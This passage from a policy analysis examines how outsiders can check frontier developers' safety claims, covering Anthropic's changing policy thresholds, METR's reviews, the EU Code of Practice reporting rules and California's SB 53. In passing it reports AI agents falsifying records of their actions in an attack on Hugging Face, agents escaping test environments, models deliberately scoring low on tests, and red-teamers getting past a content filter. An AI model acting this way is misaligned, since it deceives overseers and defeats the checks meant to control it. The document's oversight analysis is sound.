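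According to the system card, Opus 5.5 is at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research and remains far from substituting for Anthropic's researchers. The company's internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". That summary is narrower than the rule, which requires only that Anthropic *expect* a doubling and that automation be a *plausible* cause. A company that waited for a sustained doubling and proof of the cause would be late to recognise that it had reached the threshold. The wording may differ only because the system card condenses a longer analysis, but a checker should check which test Anthropic applied.

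Either test requires a lot of judgement, because someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. When Anthropic applied an earlier threshold to Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it acknowledged that ruling out that the model had reached it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

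METR (2026) checked this claim as an outside organization. It had access to Opus 5.5 through a programming interface for ten business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR was not paid for the work. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

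Anthropic describes the outside findings as consistent with its own. This is weaker than confirmation, because METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Ten days of testing can help establish what a model can do, but a member of the public would need records of past progress, staff numbers and computing power to check whether research inside the company has sped up from its baseline and how much of any increase is due to AI.

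### What METR's reviews of the reports found

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk, which is different from testing a model. In October 2025 it examined a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was withheld from the public.

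METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February, and a revised version dated 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the March version generally presented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR published its reviews of both versions and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

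The most serious disagreement concerned the February 2026 risk report. In it, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Anthropic gave METR non-public material and planned changes to the public report, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an update that accounted for those changes. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

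METR, a specialist reviewer that had seen more than the public, found the published reasoning insufficient. This doesn't establish that the risk was high, because a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. METR gave its verdict on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, too late to affect the release decision. Anthropic has said that it will work towards completing outside reviews before the board and the Trust look at a report, and that it may later require this.

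### How a safety case would differ

A safety case sets out a claim, the argument for it, the evidence for each step and the conditions under which the claim would fail. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring them before frontier training runs continue.

Under that proposal, the developer would have to make its argument before the decision, whereas a risk report can appear months afterwards. The developer would also be arguing about a model it had not finished training, so its evidence would have to come from tests of partly trained versions and a forecast of what further training would add.

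Anthropic already uses much of this structure for misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four sub-claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely". The report also discusses how the assessment could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

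Several pieces of moderate evidence can support a strong conclusion only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20 percent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and runs two tests that are each three times as likely to find nothing wrong if the flaw is absent as if it is present. One clean result reduces the chance of a flaw to about 7.7 percent, and a second reduces it to about 2.7 percent if the tests are independent. If both tests would miss the flaw for the same reason, such as the model behaving well whenever it recognises a test, the second result adds nothing and the chance stays at about 7.7 percent. A good safety case would therefore have to explain why its tests would not all miss the same flaw.

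The table applies a safety case to the claim about AI progress. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

| Element | Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 | A possible safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Internal measures show no sustained doubling attributable to AI | AI has not doubled the rate of progress and will not do so before 31 March |
| Argument | The model resembles Mythos 5.1 and is far from replacing research staff | Progress is running at 1.3 times the baseline, and the measure would have detected a rate of 2 |
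| Evidence | Internal measures, and consistent findings from outside testing | Dated scores for every model, the baseline calculation, and figures for staff and computing power |
| Conditions for failure | None stated | The rate reaches 1.6 times the baseline, or a reviewer finds an error that could hide a doubling |
| What follows from failure | Not stated in the summary; the policy commits Anthropic to further safety work at the threshold | Training stops until an outside reviewer accepts a new case |

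The failure conditions would be the most useful addition. If Anthropic later published scores that implied a rate of 1.7, outsiders could say that the case had failed without settling whether AI research was close to accelerating out of control. A developer might reasonably object that it can't yet choose a threshold like 1.6 confidently, but it could choose one provisionally and explain any later change.

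A company can write a weak safety case as easily as a weak risk report, and METR's criticism of the February report could apply to a safety case too. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. It recommends that third parties decide whether the arguments are good enough for the whole industry, preferably under government rules.

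### When the company rewrites the rule

A company can also stay in compliance by changing its promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In practice, this was a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Version 3.0 replaced it with a promise to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and that delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

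Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused, it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and less careful rivals that continued would set the pace of development. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it can promise alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances.

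The argument has some force, because pausing alone does little good if a more reckless developer takes the lead. Earlier versions of the policy also allowed for changes if competitors did not make similar commitments. But a promise is most useful to outsiders when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic dropped this one before facing the situation it feared. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. GovAI says other companies may weaken their commitments too.

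The new wording is also harder to enforce. Under the old pledge, a critic had to show that Anthropic had continued without adequate safeguards. Now the critic also has to show what Anthropic knew about its competitors, and the company says it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

Smaller revisions can matter too. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its first policy. A new version of the policy, published the same day, extended the interval to six months because the company thought the shorter one led to rushed testing. Anthropic was right to disclose the lapse, and its reason for the extension is plausible. But anyone who judged the late tests against the new policy would have found no lapse.

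Anthropic changed its biological threshold on 26 May 2026, two days before it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Previously, a model crossed the threshold by significantly helping a moderately resourced team with expert support. Now the model has to substitute for a scarce specialist. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and objects that the system card described the revision as a clarification. He is right about the level of help required, but the new threshold also includes less severe damage, comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas the old text concerned damage far beyond it.

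### What the record of a decision needs

The threshold for automated AI research has changed even more often:

| In force from | Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | At one level, fully automating entry-level research work; at a higher one, dramatically speeding up the growth in models' effective scale |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | The ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
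| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | A doubling of progress in AI capabilities, as distinct from researchers' productivity |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | A doubling of the observed or expected pace; AI that only offsets a slowdown does not count |

Anthropic could truthfully have reported that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold in February and that Opus 5.5 was below it in September, but the two statements would have meant different things because the definition of the threshold had changed. To compare them, an outsider needs a permanent copy of every version of the definition, with the date it took effect. Anthropic keeps its old versions online, which makes comparisons like the one in this table possible.

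Outsiders also need a change log that lists every altered commitment and the reason for each change. Anthropic promises to record the differences between versions, and its entries for small revisions are helpful. But its entry for version 3.0, the largest revision, is two sentences and a link. The company's policy page has a file marking the changed wording for each later revision up to version 3.3, but none for version 3.0. *Silent Revision* found that Anthropic had dropped a promise to delete model weights without mentioning it, and such a file would have made the removal easier to spot.

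The record should then give the date of each decision to train, deploy or continue, and the number of the version in force at the time. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for state law, so the record should also identify which document each conclusion refers to.

If the rule changes between the first test and the decision, the developer should report the result under both wordings. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic could have stated whether the model crossed the biological threshold as worded on 25 May and on 26 May. If it crossed neither version, readers would have no reason to suspect that the company changed the threshold so the model would pass.

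## The report that developers file with the EU AI Office

In the European Union, Anthropic and several other large developers have agreed to give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a Safety and Security Model Report on each of their most advanced models. Anthropic decides what goes into its own risk reports and can rewrite the rules for them, but with this report it also has to satisfy a regulator. The AI Office receives the report almost without redactions and can ask for the records behind it, while the public may see only a summary.

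### The law and the code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in more detail how providers can do this. The European Commission publishes the official text, dated 10 July 2025, and describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

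The Code has 40 measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). The measures that implement Article 55 are in the Safety and Security chapter, which independent experts drafted under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Every company that follows the chapter has to assess four risks: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

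The Commission's September 2026 list of signatories has 21 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Only a few signatories build models advanced enough for that chapter to apply to them.

The chapter states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so a company that follows it has good evidence in its favour. But Article 55 still sets the legal duty. A company could run all its biology tests and file a complete report on time, but badly misjudge how an attacker would use the model. It would have kept its promises about reporting, and the AI Office could still find that it failed to assess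 the risk properly.

A company's signature is even weaker evidence that it has kept its commitments. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that it will not necessarily treat a company as having broken its commitments for failing to implement them all immediately after signing. A company can also withdraw its signature at any time.

### What goes into the report

Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model's architecture, training and abilities, and how people use it, including any use in building or testing other models. It lists the versions it offers or uses and explains how their risks and safeguards differ. It also supplies the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything. The measure does not explicitly list an identifier of the snapshot that the company tested. But under Measure 7.3 the company reports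 how scores compare across versions, and it could hardly do that without saying which versions it had tested.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Under Measure 4.1, the company must already have defined measurable risk levels for each of the four risks, including at least one level per risk that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. Measure 4.2 allows the company to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

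Anthropic's public summary for Opus 5.5 had no failure conditions of this kind, although its report to the AI Office may have included some. A vague condition, such as "The justification fails if significant new evidence emerges", would be very hard to apply. If the condition were instead "The justification fails if outside testers get past our biology filters in more than 5 percent of attempts", the AI Office could compare it with a published result.

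Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. The company provides "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and describes the tasks, scoring, elicitation and, where applicable, human baseline. It also compares the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out. Much of this overlaps with STREAM, but here a signatory that left out a relevant test would break its promise. The weakness is that the company first judges which tests are relevant, and the AI Office could notice an omission only if it had a list of everything the company ran.

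Unlike STREAM, the chapter also sets standards for the tests themselves. Appendix 3 calls for elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could achieve and that reduces the risk of a model deliberately scoring low. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The company must report the access, time and other resources its testers received, so the AI Office could ask why a team had, for example, only eight days.

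Under Measure 7.4, the company includes in its report any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why it chose those evaluators. It can do without outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has met the chapter's conditions for a safe comparison, or if the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

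The chapter defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. That would clearly exclude a subsidiary, but it is less clear whether it would exclude a group that takes no payment and uses a large amount of free computing, as METR did at OpenAI. Evaluators can also send the account of their access and resources directly to the AI Office, so the office could learn about a rushed test even if the company preferred not to mention it.

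The "similarly safe or safer" exception also needs scrutiny. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on a set of light tests, but a company may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk. If the company compares each new model only with the one before it, these increases could add up, as in the ratcheting that McCaslin and colleagues describe.

Under Measure 7.5, developers should report wider changes in the risks, such as a training method that improves models in a new way. One example in the measure is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. This matters for evaluations because the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out their motives.

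### How much five samples can show

For each relevant evaluation, the company has to provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Readers can use them to check the company's summary against what the model did. But five is a small number. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random samples is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a model cheats in 10 percent of runs, five samples have about a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one instance of cheating. If it cheats in 1 percent of runs, the chance is about 5 percent.

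| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance with 5 samples | Chance with 50 samples | Chance with 299 samples | Samples needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 97 percent | Over 99 percent | Over 99 percent | 5 |
| 10 percent | 41 percent | Over 99 percent | Over 99 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 39 percent | 95 percent | 299 |
| 0.3 percent | 1.5 percent | 14 percent | 59 percent | About 1,000 |

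A reader who finds nothing wrong in five samples can rule out very little, because at the usual 95 percent confidence level the behaviour could still be present in up to 45 percent of runs. In the Hugging Face investigation, agents falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7 percent of the largest set of transcripts. Five transcripts drawn at random from that set would have included such a case about 30 percent of the time, and the reader would still have had to notice it.

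Five samples are more useful for finding common faults. If a model refused 20 of 100 questions, five samples would include at least one refusal about two-thirds of the time. They would also show roughly how hard the questions were.

A report on ten evaluations would include at least 50 samples in total, which gives a 39 percent chance of catching a behavior that the model shows in 1 percent of runs on every test. The larger total would not help much in finding a fault in only one test, such as a bug that lets the model read the answers.

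The company must also supply transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, however rare. If its staff found one run in which the model broke out of its test environment, the company would have to include it even if the random sample had missed it. This rule covers only the cases the company knows about and considers important.

The AI Office may ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples. The chapter does not say how many that is, but the Office can calculate a starting point. To look for behaviour that would matter at a rate of 1 percent, it should ask for about 300 samples. For a 33-question test that the company ran once, it could ask for all 33. For long agent tests, 300 transcripts might be more than its staff could read. They would then have to choose, as METR's investigators did, between reading a few themselves and relying on AI reviewers.

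All these figures assume that the samples are random, but the company draws them itself. If the behaviour occurs in 10 percent of runs, a dishonest employee who drew two sets of five would have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one set without the behaviour to submit. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of all the runs and choosing the sample from it.

### When the report arrives and when it must change

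Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office gets access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company can redact only what national security law requires. The AI Office therefore receives the other details that the company withholds from the public, whereas the Seoul commitments left open who would receive them.

A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still provide an interim report without delay, explaining its reasons for proceeding and describing any wider changes in the risks. The interim report need not include the test results, the samples or the outside evaluators' reports, so the Office may at first receive the company's conclusion without most of the evidence. For a model released on Monday 5 October 2026, the full report could arrive as late as 26 October.

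The three-week delay applies only to the report. The company must still finish its full risk assessment before release. But new models can now come out three weeks apart, as Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 did, so the full report on one model could arrive on the day the company launches the next.

A company has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. The examples in Measure 7.6 include:

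- one of the failure conditions in the report has come about;
- the model has new abilities or tools, or people use it in a materially different way;
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- better evaluation methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before it releases the change. If something else triggers the update, it has a "reasonable amount of time". It must then give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it, with a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

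The company must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. A company that releases a better model every few months might therefore rarely file a six-month update, though it would have to file a new report for each new model.

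The July attack on Hugging Face is a test of these rules. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, which looks like a reason for OpenAI to reconsider its report on that model. Another measure in the chapter requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so if the measure applied, the first report was due by 25 July. The AI Office can check both dates, but outsiders can't unless someone publishes them.

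### What the company files, keeps and publishes

The Safety and Security Model Report is one of three kinds of disclosure. Measure 10.1 covers records the company keeps in case the AI Office asks for them, and Measure 10.2 covers what the company publishes.

| Layer | What it contains | Who can see it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report filed (Measures 7.1 to 7.7) | The model, the reasons for proceeding, the test results, samples and outside reports | The AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
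| Records kept (Measure 10.1) | Detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards; key decisions; reasons for choosing particular methods | The AI Office, if it asks | At least 10 years for the detailed descriptions |
| Public summary (Measure 10.2) | High-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards | Everyone | Only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

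The 10-year retention period runs from the day the company places the model on the market. The chapter gives this period for descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into larger systems, the evaluations and the safeguards. The record of key decisions is in a separate list, for which the chapter states no period. That record could include the minutes of the meeting at which executives approved the model, so a careful company would keep it for 10 years as well.

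The second list also includes the company's reasons for choosing a method. For example, if it tested a model with a quiz when other developers were using laboratory studies, it should be able to explain why. The company can compile these records after the AI Office asks for them. This saves work, but an explanation written two years after a decision is weaker evidence than a dated memo written when the decision was made.

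Neither list explicitly mentions complete transcripts. But the AI Office's right to request more samples makes sense only if the company has kept them, so the company should keep them for as long as the Office might request them. Otherwise, it could keep a detailed description of a test for 10 years and have nothing to check it against.

The public layer is the weakest of the three. A company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" for dealing with systemic risks, and may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish one for a similarly safe or safer model. The measure does not prescribe a format, so a company could argue that its ordinary system card is the summary. The company would help readers by saying so and listing what it had removed.

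EU law also requires the AI Office to protect confidential information in the reports, so the public can't normally compare the summary with the full version. Only the AI Office could notice that a company had told it about an alarming result but left it out of the summary.

### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

Much of the chapter depends on general terms. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. It defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best method at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

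The definition of best practice gives the companies a lot of influence over the standard they have to meet. If they all used the same easy biology test, it could count as best practice. They have less control over the higher standard, state of the art, because academics, governments and outside testers also contribute to the forefront of research. The chapter requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluations and elicitation, so a company cannot defend a weak test just by showing that its competitors use it.

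The Virology Capabilities Test shows how the standard could work. SecureBio had not yet recommended the harder format when OpenAI tested o3. A company that used the easier format a year later would have to explain why it had not followed the recommendation of the test's creators, and the AI Office could ask to see that explanation under Measure 10.1. A company with a good reason to use the easier format, such as comparing a new model with an old one, could report both scores.

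Because the state of the art changes quickly, a company should record when it chose its method and which alternatives it considered. Under Measure 7.6, a material improvement in evaluation methods can also be a reason to update the report.

Earlier versions of the Code took a more precise approach, with performance indicators meant to show whether a company had met a commitment. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the drafters dropped these indicators from the third draft. A hypothetical indicator for elicitation might have been the share of dangerous-capability tests that the company ran on a version of its model with refusals removed. The AI Office could have compared that number across companies without first deciding what counts as state of the art.

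But a company could do well on that indicator by removing refusals from a model and then giving it poor tools. The final text keeps some numbers that the AI Office can easily check, mostly for time limits and records: the five samples, the 15 business days, the six-month update and the 10-year retention period. To decide whether a company tested well enough, the Office needs experts who can say how the tests could have been better.

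### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July, but the duties on model providers already apply, as stated in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

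The Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

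A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Mondaq, if the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU.

In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). These environments could matter more than the threat of a recall, because until the Office can repeat a test, it has to judge a company's elicitation largely from the company's own description.

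On 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had answered the first requests and reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Her last point suggests that stricter deadlines alone would not solve the problem, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

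*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the new questions also cover how the two companies have changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers should overlap with the companies' Safety and Security Model Reports. If OpenAI told the AI Office in November that it had revised its view of a risk, the Office could check whether OpenAI had also updated its report on the relevant model.

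In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. Their criticism is reasonable, because each company chooses the five samples it has to submit. The AI Office already has the legal power to ask for more, but it may not have enough people and equipment to examine what it receives.

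### Guidance for signatories, and companies outside the Code

The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, in which companies discuss how to apply the Code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses and how to use information about a model's use after release. A marginal-risk clause lets a company take more risk if a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model, and Anthropic's policy also allows for this argument. The Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. It would be hard to show that a company's circumstances were not exceptional.

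The Commission supplies a standard form for the Code's Transparency chapter. For the Safety and Security chapter, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is an unofficial model of the framework a company needs, with a section on what the company's reports should contain. A standard form for the reports would make companies easier to compare. It could, for example, have a separate box for each failure condition and one for the date executives approved the release.

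Companies that have not signed the Code still have to comply with Article 55. They must tell the AI Office what measures they have taken and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's practices with the Code's measures one by one. For instance, a company might give the Office direct access to all its transcripts instead of the five random samples. The company should then state in its gap analysis that this would be better evidence than the Code requires.

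Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how they work. This gives companies a practical reason to sign. It also means the Office could have more detailed evidence about a company that refused to sign than about one that signed and filed only the minimum.

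## California's published frameworks and transparency reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and a summary of their test results, so anyone can compare the two. By contrast, most of what companies file with the EU AI Office stays confidential.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. Critics of SB 1047 objected to its new liability for harms caused by AI and to its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 tries to put their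 advice into practice, and a California State Assembly committee described the bill as "very light-touch".

### Which companies and models the law covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward this total. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ for later training, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

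The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report with each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but do not need a safety framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU Code of Practice, is not on the list.

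### What a developer has to produce

| Document | What it contains | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | How the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and internal use | The public | Reviewed at least once a year; material changes published, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report, basic part (all frontier developers) | Release date, intended uses, restrictions on use, languages, types of output, and contact details | The public | By the time the company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model |
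| Transparency report, risk part (large developers) | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework | The public | The same deadline |
| Summary of risks from internal use (large developers) | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
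| Critical safety incident report (all frontier developers) | The date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |

The summaries of internal use cover a period that a transparency report misses, since a company may use a model for months before releasing it. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office must publish an annual report on safety incidents, with names removed, but it has no similar duty for the internal-use summaries. The public will therefore not know whether the Office received a particular summary.

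Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could ask for it. The statute has no matching rule for test logs and transcripts, so a company could delete the records behind a redacted paragraph while keeping the paragraph itself.

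SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their framework, either. The ban extends beyond official documents, so a company could be liable if an executive told a journalist that it had run every test in its framework, knowing that staff had skipped two. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

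Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that this does little to deter companies of this size. She cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU's limit of 3 percent of turnover would allow a fine of up to $600 million for a company with that revenue. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than California's penalty.

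### A system card as a transparency report

A developer can meet the statute's transparency report requirement by publishing the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. The large companies already published these, so a separate report would mostly have repeated them. But readers may have to search a long technical document for the four summaries the law requires. An index listing each requirement and the page that meets it would solve this.

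For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published with a new coding model on 5 February 2026, reports the results of three cybersecurity tests. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one of them, CVE-Bench, because it had trouble getting the rest to work on its systems.

According to the card, the red-teamers OpenAI hired to attack the filter that blocks dangerous requests worked with earlier models, from GPT-5.2-thinking in December to GPT-5.2-Codex in January. OpenAI acknowledges that the new model could change some of the results, but thinks the difference would be small. The red-teamers submitted 21 general-purpose methods for getting past the filter, six of which worked on all the sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own general-purpose method in about ten hours. That method succeeded on 77.8 percent of a set of forbidden requests when allowed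 up to 200 attempts at each.

OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the red-teamers' findings, citing the nature of the methods and its other safeguards. Readers can see the evidence against that decision.

The statute does not require any of this detail, though it encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in their disclosures. A large developer could write only that it had assessed the model under its framework, found that the model had reached no threshold, involved one outside evaluator and applied its usual safeguards. Those few lines would arguably contain all four summaries.

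### How the law can reward vague promises

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The developer chooses the tests, thresholds and safeguards, but it violates state law if it fails to follow the framework.

Because a company can break the law by breaking its own published promise, it has a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to finish five named tests on the final version of each model ten days before release, while another promises to conduct "appropriate evaluations". If both skip one of those five tests, the first has broken the law, but the second can argue that the test was not appropriate.

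Making more specific promises increases the chance that even a careful company will break one. Suppose a company makes 20 specific promises about each release and has a 95 percent chance of keeping each one. If the lapses are independent, it will break at least one promise in about 64 percent of releases (1 − 0.95²⁰). An equally careful company that makes only two specific promises will break at least one in about 10 percent. The Attorney General would have more grounds for suing the first company, although it gives the public far more to check.

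Publishing a framework that does not comply with the statute is a violation, so a company must address all ten subjects. But it only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks published by large companies sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

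A company can also change its framework at any time, and has 30 days to publish a material change. If it raised a threshold on 1 March and released a model on 10 March, it could publish the new threshold as late as 31 March. Until then, outsiders would judge the release by the old threshold. The statute does not specify which version of the framework applies to the release.

### Separate documents for the law

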